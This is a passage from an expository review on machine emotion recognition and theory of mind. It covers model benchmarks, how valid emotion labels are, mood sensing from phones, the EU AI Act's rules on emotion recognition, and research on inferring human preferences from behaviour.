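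The sound and video did affect the models. When Kim and colleagues replaced them with sound and video from an unrelated conversation, accuracy was lower in every case than with the matching recordings, and one model scored 3.7 points below its result with text alone. Mismatched video can therefore easily mislead a system even when genuine video does little to help it.

Many of these scores come from older models. The most recent models named in the results include GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The stronger GPT-6 Astra appears in one of the studies below, but only as the researchers' coding assistant.

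### Does training on emotion help?

On the video clips in Ravi and colleagues' test, a small model trained for the task beat every frontier model they tried. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model, on 10 hours of video labelled by experts and 9.5 hours labelled by another model. Its score rose from about 20 to 44.0, compared with 40.9 for the best frontier model. A similar model for sound scored 58.1, compared with 54.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that difference was too uncertain to count as a clear win.

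*UEmo-D1* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 41 test datasets covering six tasks, including faces, voices, conversations and sarcasm. The paper's own specialised model, also called UEmo-D1, scored highest, averaging 75.6%, although it was smaller than most of the others. General-purpose models averaged between 54% and 62%, with Gemini 3.5 Flash the best of them. Five earlier models that other researchers had trained for emotion averaged between 30% and 55%, even when each used the better of two answering methods.

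Training on emotion may mainly help with material like the training material, which would reconcile these results. Ravi and colleagues trained and tested on clips that raters had labelled under the same rules. All the training recordings were online videos, as were 75 of the 85 test recordings. UEmo-D1 was trained on nearly a million examples from the same collection as its test data. The older specialised models, by contrast, were tested with unfamiliar datasets, reworded instructions and shuffled answer options.

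Wu and colleagues tested this more directly by varying which tasks they used for training. The table shows accuracy on three of the six tasks and the average for all six.

| Trained on | Faces | Voices | Conversations | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion tasks (starting model) | 34.5% | 47.0% | 64.7% | 54.1% |
| Faces only | 65.4% | 45.2% | 57.2% | 57.7% |
| Voices only | 38.4% | 73.7% | 64.1% | 58.7% |
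| Everything except faces | 30.2% | 74.4% | 77.9% | 69.8% |
| All six tasks | 66.8% | 72.8% | 77.6% | 75.6% |

Training a model on faces nearly doubled its accuracy on faces but made it worse at voices and conversations. Training on the five other tasks left it slightly worse at faces than it was before any emotion training. If these models were gaining a general understanding of emotion, training on one task should have helped more with the others.

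The same specialised model can lead on one test and trail on another. In a different part of the MER competition, versions of AffectGPT with extra emotion training scored about 60 at naming finer emotions, compared with 47 for the best general-purpose model there. The general-purpose models were fairly old, which would have made them easier to beat. AffectGPT averaged 42.5% at best on Wu and colleagues' tests, and scored 44.7% on Gao and colleagues' questions about single videos, not far above guessing.

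A model trained on human labels may partly learn how a particular group of raters uses words such as "interest" and "confidence". This could explain why Ravi and colleagues' small model scored higher than individual trained raters, since a model trained on pooled labels can learn the group's habits without any one rater's personal habits. Training probably improves the model's perception as well, but a test against labels from the same group of raters cannot separate the two effects.

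General-purpose models are more relevant than purpose-built systems to whether a machine can learn emotion without being designed to. Their scores show that broad training gives a system a useful ability to recognise emotion, often a more flexible one than older specialised training did. The scores don't prove that this learning was undesigned, since the models' training may have included emotion labels. Purpose-built systems show that labels still help considerably when a developer knows exactly which signals matter and who will judge the answers.

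### Why written and live tests give different results

The 81% on written scenarios is accuracy on questions with a few set answers. The 41 on conversation clips is a modified F1 for signals that may occur together or not at all, so the gap does not mean that models are half as good at reading live emotion. The people who provided the human scores also had very different tasks.

Written scenarios are still easier than video for a language model, because the writer has already picked out most of the relevant facts. Alfonso's story includes the one fact that matters, that the supervisor was unpleasant, and leaves out irrelevant details. Novels and advice columns are full of similar links between events and feelings. In a video, a system has to notice a pause, decide whether it means hesitation, and ignore meaningless movements. In 47% of Ravi and colleagues' video test clips, the right answer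 was that no signal was present.

A good score on written scenarios therefore does not show that a system would notice the relevant facts for itself or respond well. GPT-5 had the second-best accuracy in Lv and colleagues' study, but when judges compared the models' replies in emotional conversations, it came last of nine in Chinese and eighth in English. In one conversation, the user had prepared an anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then gave a structured list of ways to communicate, while a higher-rated model named the hurt she had only implied.

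A system can pass a test on recordings by labeling a hesitant voice correctly, without any idea of why the speaker is hesitating or what they will do next. *From Surface to Depth* (2026) introduces a test that also scores the appraisals a model gives as evidence for its answer. The clips are short and show people the system has never met, so the scores are little evidence of what it could learn from months with one person. Observers supplied the answers counted as correct in these video tests, except on whether two people already knew each other, and they may have been wrong about what the people in the clips felt.

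## How much does behaviour reveal about what a person feels?

Nobody can directly check what another person feels, so researchers have to choose a substitute. Most emotion datasets record what observers thought a person felt, or which emotion an actor was trying to portray. Even a perfect score on these datasets may therefore show only that a machine agrees with observers.

### Four substitutes for the truth

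Asking people what they feel is the obvious remedy, but Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) list its drawbacks in *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, a long review of research on faces and emotion. People have to judge their own state and put it into words. Some are emotional without noticing it, and some cannot describe their feelings, a condition called alexithymia. People also misremember past feelings, and when researchers survey them several times a day to avoid this, they skip many of the surveys.

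Observers' labels are cheaper, and researchers can collect as many as they like for each clip. Averaging the labels reduces the effect of any one observer's quirks, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most observers share. If all ten observers of a clip mistake a polite smile for happiness, the averaged label will also be happiness.

Researchers have not found a physiological signature for any emotion. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance (which rises with sweating) can rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in other emotions. Individual studies do find bodily or brain patterns that separate one emotion from another, but the patterns differ from study to study. The search is also partly circular, because researchers must know who is angry before they can find the signature of anger, and they usually rely on what participants report or on their own judgement.

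Researchers can also try to induce an emotion. For instance, they may show people a snake and assume that they feel fear. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment that gave babies a biscuit and then took it away. The babies scowled, and the experimenters concluded that seven-month-olds express anger. Members of the same team later decided that the movements showed distress more generally.

All four methods depend on human judgement at some point. Self-report is still the best of them for finding out what a person feels, because only that person has direct access to the feeling. The other three need self-reports, or something like them, to show that they measure feelings.

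### When speakers and observers disagree

The choice of substitute can greatly change a system's score. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on podcast clips that observers had rated for valence and arousal, then tested them on recordings of people who talked for about two minutes and rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. Observers had also rated these recordings, in shorter segments. The table gives the *concordance correlation*, which is 1 if two sets of ratings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

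| What the model predicted | Agreement with observers | Agreement with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal, from sound | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Arousal, from words | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Valence, from sound | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Valence, from words | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The model that used sound had learned to judge how excited a speaker seemed, but this was almost unrelated to how excited the speaker reported feeling. The observers did no better. The agreement between their average ratings for each recording and the speakers' ratings was −0.18 for arousal and 0.35 for valence. The model that used words was almost as close to the speakers' valence ratings as the observers who had watched them. More training on observers' labels would probably not have brought it much closer.

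Observers and speakers agreed much more closely in a second dataset, at 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. The speakers were acting, and they rated themselves after watching their own recordings. That made them partly observers too, which may explain much of the agreement.

Predictions of valence improved when people talked about something that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had an open language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate the personal significance of each recording's content from 1 to 5. Agreement between the same model's valence predictions and the speakers' reports was 0.8 for the most significant content and close to zero for the two lowest levels. The researchers checked only a tenth of the significance ratings, and only for obvious errors, but the pattern is plausible because a person describing a parent's illness gives a listener more evidence of their feelings than a person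 describing a film.

Written messages can also mislead observers about what a person feels. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compares the emotions that people reported feeling in customer-service chats with those that outside annotators saw in their messages. Of the messages that either group labelled with desire, 91% got that label only from the annotators. For gratitude, the figure was 56%. The annotators may have relied on words such as "want" and "thank you", which people often write without feeling much.

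*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) reports that human annotators' emotion labels matched writers' own labels better when the annotators were demographically similar to the writers. Giving language models the writers' demographic details improved the models' labels only marginally.

### What a scowl reveals about anger

Many people believe that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger. Barrett and colleagues split this belief into testable claims. An expression is *reliable* if people usually make it when they feel the emotion, and *specific* if they seldom make it otherwise. A useful sign of emotion must also *generalise* across people and situations.

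The review's evidence on reliability comes from a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, and the average for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. By the review's standards, a figure between 20% and 39% is weak evidence for the common belief, and strong evidence starts at 70%. Most of these studies took place in laboratories, but results elsewhere are similar. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in one and 25 of 119 in the other smiled in the way psychologists associate with real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

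In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Barrett's later opinion piece in Scientific American, *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, gives a figure of about 35% for people in urban cultures, counting partial scowls. People also scowl when they are concentrating, hear a bad pun or have gas.

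How often they scowl without anger is much less certain, because most studies do not report it. *Emotion stereotypes in generative AI*, a page on the website of Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, says that people in Western cultures are not angry about half the times they scowl. Bayes' rule shows what follows from these figures:

*P*(anger | scowl) = *P*(scowl | anger) × *P*(anger) / *P*(scowl)

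The rule needs a base rate for anger. In *The Role of Co-occurring Emotions and Personality Traits in Anger Expression*, people who answered repeated surveys over two weeks reported anger on about 6.2% of occasions. At that rate, 62 of every 1,000 moments involve anger. If people scowl in 35% of those 62, they scowl in about 22. If half of all scowls occur without anger, another 22 fall among the remaining 938 moments, so people scowl in about 2.3% of the moments when they aren't angry.

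On these numbers, seeing a scowl raises the probability of anger from 6% to 50%. An observer who always treats a scowl as anger will be wrong half the time, as Barrett warns, but the scowl is still strong evidence of anger. Seeing no scowl lowers the probability only from 6% to 4%, because 40 of the 956 moments without a scowl involve anger, so it is weak evidence against anger.

The result depends heavily on how often people scowl when they are not angry, which is the least certain number. People who frown at screens all day may do so far more than 2.3% of the time. The result also depends on how common anger is in the situation. In *Tracking everyday emotional experiences in university students*, students chose "angry" in 1.2% of their entries, but in a heated argument anger might be as likely as not. The table shows the probability that a scowling person is angry, assuming in every case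 that angry people scowl 35% of the time.

| How common anger is | Others scowl 2.3% of the time | Others scowl 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (students' entries) | 16% | 4% |
| 6.2% (two-week surveys) | 50% | 19% |
| 50% (an argument, assumed) | 94% | 78% |

The same scowl can therefore mean that someone is almost certainly angry or almost certainly not, depending on the situation. A system given information about the situation has a large advantage over one given only a cropped face. The calculation is only illustrative, because its figures come from different groups of people. Also, most of the anger in the two-week surveys was slight, and slight anger may produce fewer scowls.

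Even a correct answer of "angry" may be incomplete. In the same surveys, people who reported anger also reported sadness 59% of the time and happiness 46% of the time.

### Is a correlation of 0.3 large or small?

In an updated meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average effect size of 0.13 for full expressions appearing with their emotions, and 0.23 when they included partial expressions. The intensity of an emotion correlated with that of its predicted expression at 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably appear with their predicted expressions.

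*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published comment on the meta-analysis, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It notes that the association is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses found in social psychology and personality research.

Both readings are defensible because they concern different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected. But squaring it gives 0.09, so the intensity of a feeling accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the intensity of the expression. That is far too little to judge a job applicant by one smile. A system that observes many faces, or one person many times, can still make use of a weak connection.

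### Six million videos

In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), the best-known reply to the sceptics, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used far more data to study whether people across cultures make similar faces in similar situations. They trained a network on human ratings of 186,744 videos and ran it on about six million videos from 144 countries, as Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* describes. A separate analysis classified the situations, such as weddings and sporting competitions.

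Each of the 16 expressions had its own pattern of association with the situations, and these patterns were 70% preserved across 12 world regions. Some expressions appeared in more than one kind of situation. Expressions of pain, for example, occurred with music as well as weightlifting, according to Cosmos' *Do facial expressions transcend culture*.

The study is good evidence that facial behaviour follows regular patterns worldwide and that a machine can detect them, but much weaker evidence about feelings. Barrett objects that the raters could label the faces only with emotion words such as "angry", not with physical descriptions such as "scowling", and that nobody could check what the people in the videos felt. Wedding guests may also smile because they know they should, and then the smile would follow the situation rather than the feeling.

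Later research by some of the same people addressed part of this gap. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people reacting to other videos, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished the emotions people experienced. This is closer to what the sceptics asked for because it connects faces to experience instead of to situations. To measure facial muscles, the researchers adapted a network first trained on VGGFace2, a large collection of faces. Expression is evidently easy to extract from such networks, as the earlier experiments on face identification suggested.

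In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate faces from photographs and rate each expression for 48 emotions and mental states. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the ratings from the imitations and found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning. Using imitations separates the expression from the original person's looks and surroundings. But the ratings record what expressions mean to people who see and copy them, so the study doesn't show what the people in the photographs felt. Several of the researchers, including Cowen, worked for Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-measuring technology.

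As a result, both camps now accept that expressions vary and that they carry some information. They still disagree about whether a face without context is enough to judge what a particular person feels, and the evidence there favours Barrett.

### Mood from phones and wearables

People smile partly to communicate, and they can fake a smile. They seldom think about what their typing speed, sleep or daily travel might reveal, so these could be more reliable signs of mood. Researchers have been testing this idea since at least 2013, when a system called MoodScope inferred people's moods from how they used their phones. StudentLife followed a group of American university students through a term in a similar way.

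Early studies mostly tested a method on a single group over a short period, which made it hard to know whether the results would hold elsewhere. For *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected several years of phone and wearable data so that researchers could train a method on one group or year and test it on another. They tried 18 algorithms for detecting depression, including some designed to carry over to new data. The algorithms showed some potential, but none generalised well enough across datasets. Depression lasts for weeks or longer, so detecting it is a different task from detecting a passing mood.

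A September 2026 study by Zhu, Yang and Thompson, *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, separates the sources of information unusually well. The researchers followed 133 adults for two weeks. Five times a day, participants rated four positive feelings, such as calm, and four negative ones, such as worry, from 1 to 7. An app recorded their location, calls and screen use. The researchers trained models on the earlier surveys and tested them on each person's last four.

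They scored the models by *R*², the share of the variation in ratings that a model explains:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the overall average)

*R*² can be misleading when people differ a lot. Suppose one person rates their worry 1, 2 and 3 on three occasions, and another rates theirs 5, 6 and 7. A program that always answers 2 for the first person and 6 for the second has an *R*² of 0.86, although it never predicts a change in either person's worry. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared every model with one that repeated each person's average from the earlier surveys.

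| Information the model used | Negative feelings | Positive feelings |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own average | 40.2% | 36.1% |
| Phone data, without knowing whose phone it was | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| Phone data and the person's identity | 36.6% | 34.8% |
| The sequence of the person's past ratings | 35.5% | 35.4% |
| All of these | 45.2% | 32.5% |

Phone data alone revealed very little about what people felt. Models that were also given the owner's identity did far better, but generally no better than guessing that person's average. Only the model with all the information beat that guess for negative feelings, and it reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.62 points on the seven-point scale. For positive feelings, it brought no significant gain.

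Even this small gain may not come from the phone data. The full model was a different type from the one that used only past ratings, and the study didn't test the full model without phone data. The individual signals were also weak. People reported slightly more negative feelings after making or receiving more calls, and slightly more positive ones after visiting a greater variety of places. None of the standardised associations reached 0.06 in either direction, on a scale where 1 would be an extremely strong effect.

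People's ratings of their own moods are also noisy, which limits how accurate any model can appear. Some of a model's apparent errors may come from the ratings it is tested against.

### Familiar people and strangers

The 4.6% in the table comes from a model that had trained on earlier data from the same 133 people, so the model would probably do worse with strangers. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models barely beat chance at detecting feelings in people whose data they had not trained on.

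Other recent studies also found that models fitted to one person predict better than general ones. *Development of personalized machine learning models for predicting panic attacks* used data from smart rings to predict the weeks in which 39 students would have panic attacks. Models fitted to individual students did 1.17 times as well as chance, while a general model did no better than chance. *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* describes an earlier two-week study of 220 students with a similar result. But it notes that the study never compared its models with each student's average mood, so the personal models may have learned little beyond which students tended to be gloomy.

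Longer observation improves predictions for some people more than others. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* covers a year and compares its predictions with a simple personal baseline. Phone and wearable data improved predictions of daily depressive symptoms for only some participants, and no single set of signals worked for everyone. Staying at home all day, for example, might be a bad sign for one person but enjoyable for another.

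These results matter for undesigned learning because the most useful data were each person's own reports of how they felt. An app that learns from clicks and movements has no such reports. It might detect that a user behaves differently on certain days, but it could not tell whether those days were sad or just busy. A formal proof shows that behaviour alone cannot even establish what a person prefers without assumptions about how they make decisions. A chatbot has more to learn from, since its users often tell it how they feel.

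### The EU's definition of emotion recognition

Doubts about the science have influenced European law. *Recital 44* of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is one of the introductory passages that explain the Act's rules. It expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that aim to infer emotions, because expressions vary across cultures and situations and even within one person. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings, which correspond to three of the criteria in Barrett and colleagues' review.

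Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned emotion inference in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban reflects concerns about intrusiveness as well as accuracy. A system that read employees' feelings perfectly might be more intrusive than one that guessed.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. The law firm Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* treats purpose as the first element of this definition. Biometric data is personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Facial images are one example, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 44*. According to Mishcon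 de Reya's *Recital 18*, the definition covers emotions such as happiness, shame and amusement but not physical states such as pain or fatigue.

An unintended ability can fall outside this definition in two ways. A chatbot that infers a user's frustration only from the meaning of a typed message is not using biometric data. A face-identification network uses biometric data, but its purpose is to identify people, even if its internal activity also separates happy faces from fearful ones. Phone data is harder to classify because typing rhythm is arguably a behavioural characteristic, but a list of calls probably is not.

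Using such an ability can change the legal position. If an employer asks a general-purpose model to judge from video which employees are unhappy, the employer supplies a purpose the developer did not have, which is to infer emotions. The ban's reach in practice is less clear, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* calls its scope "not entirely straightforward". It would be particularly hard to apply the ban to a model that adjusts its replies to employees' moods because doing so earned better ratings in training, since the developer and the employer may both be unaware that it is inferring emotions.

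## Can human psychology be learned without a built-in model of the mind?

A programmer who wants a machine to understand people can write some psychology into it, such as the rule that people feel disappointed when they get less than they expected. The alternative is to train a general-purpose network on human behaviour or writing and let it learn the psychology from that data, as the language models described earlier did. The goal of both is what psychologists call *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel.

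### Writing the psychology in

In *Affective cognition*, Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015) built an explicit model around the gambling experiment described earlier, in which observers judged how someone would feel after spinning a wheel for money. The observers' ratings gave *P*(*e* | *o*), the probability of an emotion given an outcome. Bayes' rule, used earlier to find the probability of anger given a scowl, turns this into *P*(*o* | *e*), the probability of an outcome given an emotion.

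To test whether people reason this way, they hid the wheel's result from 122 new observers, showed them the gambler's emotions on a set of sliders, and asked how likely each of three results was. The model's answers correlated with the observers' at 0.81. The answers from two halves of the observers correlated with each other at 0.90, so the model had little room to do better.

In another experiment, observers saw the result together with a computer-generated face. The model combined the two clues as follows, where *f* is the face and ∝ means "is proportional to":

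*P*(*e* | *o*, *f*) ∝ *P*(*e* | *o*) × *P*(*e* | *f*) / *P*(*e*)

Suppose 50% of all gamblers are happy, 80% of those who win a certain amount are happy, and 30% of those with a certain frown are happy. For a gambler who wins that amount and has that frown, "happy" scores 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.48 and "unhappy" scores 0.2 × 0.7 / 0.5 = 0.28, so the probability that the gambler is happy is 63%. A clearer frown counts for more, so if only 10% of gamblers with the frown are happy, the probability drops to 31%.

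This rule matched the observers' ratings better (a correlation of 0.81) than using the face alone (0.73) or the result alone (0.69). *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* later applied the same rule and found that people combine the two clues only to a limited extent, which varies with the emotion and the observer.

In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) modelled the "Split or Steal" game from the British television show *Golden Balls*. The game is a richer situation than spinning a wheel because the players make decisions and can betray each other. Two players secretly choose whether to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

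The model starts by inferring what a player values and expects from the player's choice, a method called *inverse planning*. The possible values include money, not ending up worse off than the other player, not taking more than a fair share, and being seen to hold such values. Suppose half of all players trust their opponent to split. If 80% of these trusting players split, compared with 20% of the others, then a player who splits is 80% likely to be trusting, and a betrayal would probably surprise them.

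The model then computes appraisals: how well the outcome satisfied the player's values, how it compared with what the player expected, and what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. Finally, it converts the appraisals into strengths of 20 emotions, including envy, guilt and relief. It learned this last step from the predictions of 554 observers.

The researchers tested the model against 1,512 other observers, who saw each player's photograph and a short description, such as "Software engineer at Google". They also tested two cut-down versions of the model. The table gives concordance correlations, first for the predictions themselves and then for how predictions for particular players differed from those for players in general.

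| Version of the model | All predictions | Differences between players |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| No inference from the player's choice | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Money as the only value | 0.66 | 0.12 |

The version that left out what a player's choice revealed could not capture the observers' predictions of surprise at all. Both cut-down versions could barely tailor predictions to individuals.

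The games were hypothetical, so there were no real feelings to check the predictions against. The model reproduces what observers think people feel, which Houlihan and colleagues say was their aim. For evidence about actual feelings, they cite an earlier study in which a classifier used ratings of 25 appraisals to identify which of 14 emotions people reported in 6,000 real events. It was correct 51% of the time.

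The explicit approach also takes a lot of work. A programmer can list what is at stake in a game with two choices, but a family wedding involves far more, and somebody would have to decide in advance which of the guests' values matter.

### Learning it from behaviour

*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind, was an early attempt to learn a model of the mind from data. Their network, ToMnet, observed simple artificial agents moving around a grid and learned to predict their actions. Some agents could see only part of the grid, and ToMnet implicitly learned that they could have false beliefs about the rest, although nobody had given it a definition of belief.

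ToMnet's designers built in some psychology, with one component for an agent's lasting character and another for its current mental state. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) notes that ToMnet needed a large amount of training data, even though the agents it was trained on were much simpler than people.

Centaur is a model that learned to predict human choices from data. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's language model, on 160 psychology experiments written out as text. These contained more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. The experiments mostly concerned subjects such as gambling, learning and memory, so Centaur provides more evidence about learning human psychology in general than about learning emotion.

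In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also performed well when the researchers changed a task's story, replacing spaceships with magic carpets, and when they gave participants three options instead of two. It even did well on logical reasoning problems, a type of task its additional training did not include.

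Critics object that predicting choices is not the same as explaining them. Binz and colleagues use Centaur to improve explanations by finding choices that it predicts correctly but a simple theory gets wrong. Researchers can then examine those choices for something the theory has missed.

Other critics found that Centaur still predicted choices well after they removed the instructions telling participants what to do. Its predictions therefore can't depend entirely on how people understand the task, and may depend partly on patterns in the choices themselves, such as a habit of repeating the last answer. Those patterns are real features of human behaviour, so the predictions are still useful.

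### Why behaviour cannot settle what someone wants

Even a system that predicted every choice perfectly would not necessarily know what the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a theorem about this. They describe a person using a *reward function* *R*, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a *planner* *p*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's *policy* *π*, which is what the person does in every situation:

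*p*(*R*) = *π*

An observer sees behaviour *π* and tries to work out the planner *p* and reward function *R* that produced it. But any reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores *R* and produces the observed behaviour.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

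- The person wants nothing and just behaves as they do.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds every time.
- The person wants to do anything except what they do, and always makes the worst choice.

Each needs only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that description, because it has to reproduce the behaviour. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which the person behaves the same way but wants the opposite of what the sensible explanation says they want. The better the person is at getting what they want under the sensible explanation, the worse they are at it under the mirror image.

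Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it must describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They don't prove this last step. The rest of their argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation was very short.

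### The guest who leaves early

Suppose a guest leaves a party at half past nine. She may have been bored, in which case going home was sensible. Or she may have been anxious and left even though she wanted to stay and talk to people. If the two explanations are equally likely at first, and each gives an 80% chance that she leaves early, they are still equally likely after she leaves.

A livelier party full of strangers would help. Say a bored guest would leave that party early 20% of the time and an anxious one 90% of the time. If she leaves early again, the probability that she is anxious rises from 50% to 82%:

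*P*(anxious | leaves again) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

One more observation was enough because the observer considered only two explanations and already knew how each kind of guest would behave. But she could also prefer small groups. She would then leave both parties but happily stay at a dinner with two close friends, as an anxious guest would. If anxiety and a preference for small groups predict the same choices in every situation, an observer can never tell from her choices whether she is missing out on something she wants.

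She might say, "I wish I could have stayed." Most people would conclude that she wanted to stay, but only because they assume such remarks are usually sincere. Talking is also behaviour, and a guest who preferred small groups might say the same thing out of politeness. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions*. They are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they cannot be learned from observation alone.

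Looking inside a person's head might help too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think her cards will win. Or she may want Bob, and call because his confidence makes her think he has the better hand and will enjoy beating her. An observer could tell which from her reasoning, if they could read it and knew what each part meant. The same condition applies to researchers who use probes to look for emotions inside language models.

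The theorem is about preferences, but it also affects inferences about any emotion that depends on them. A guest who wanted to leave may feel only relief on the way home, whereas one who wanted to stay may also feel regret.

### Predicting people without knowing what they want

The theorem places no limit on predicting behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict the person perfectly. Predicting when the guest will leave is enough for a taxi company, but a friend who wants her to have a good time needs to know why she leaves. Encouraging her to stay might help if she is anxious but annoy her if she prefers small groups.

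In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a system could learn people's biases from data instead of relying on a programmer's guess. A wrong guess can lead to strange conclusions. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. If a system wrongly attributes this to a preference for short-term pleasure, it may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so the student can enjoy writing it again.

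The researchers simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around a grid where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and half of them also behaved partly at random. The system had to infer the rewards from their moves.

The first column of results shows the score a perfect planner would get by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the best possible score. The second shows how often the system predicted the moves of a perfectly rational demonstrator after the walls had moved. This figure was lower because several moves were often equally good.

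| How the system modelled the demonstrator | Reward earned (all demonstrators) | Moves predicted (rational demonstrator) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed partly random choices | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned from other tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

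Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only when the system was given either examples labelled with what the demonstrator wanted or a starting assumption that demonstrators plan well. The version with neither was the best at predicting moves but almost useless at inferring what the demonstrator wanted, much as the theorem would suggest.

Learning also reduced the reward earned, because the systems in the table used a neural network that planned only approximately. For the perfectly rational demonstrator, an exact planner raised the reward to 98.1%, from about 87% for the learned versions. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. But in their full results, the exact planner averaged only 71.9% across all 12 demonstrators, because it did very badly with some of those who behaved partly at random. All the demonstrators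 were simulated, so the experiment shows what can go wrong in principle but not how hard it is to learn real people's biases.

Biases can even make preferences easier to infer if the system accounts for those biases. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone standing near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about their preferences. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, so an observer can infer which one they prefer.

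A more recent method predicts behaviour without representing beliefs or desires at all. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, had a language model write many short programs that might explain a player's moves in a grid game, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". The method then weighs the programs by how well they fit:

*P*(program | moves) ∝ *P*(moves | program) × *P*(program)

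The most probable programs then predict the next moves. The method predicted human players' moves about as accurately as people did, and more accurately than a system that inferred the players' beliefs and goals. When the player was a scripted agent, the programs also worked on new layouts of the game, though somewhat less accurately.

The test suited the method because the researchers had asked the ten human players to act out simple routines. People were still better than the method at predicting some of these, such as moving all the pink blocks into a corner. Jha and colleagues suggest that knowing the logic of someone's decisions may amount to knowing their beliefs. That is plausible if a belief is just a disposition to act in certain ways, but knowing that logic would not reveal whether the party guest wanted to stay.

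### Does human writing supply the missing assumptions?

People face the same problem as machines when they judge each other's preferences, yet their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation.

*Simulation theory* is one explanation of how people understand other minds. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes it as using one's own mind to imagine being in someone else's position. This works to the extent that people are alike. A machine has no such starting point because it lacks human experiences, such as being nervous at a party. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, doubt that the benefits of theory of mind can be separated from the conditions in which it developed, such as the risk of injury or of exclusion from a group.

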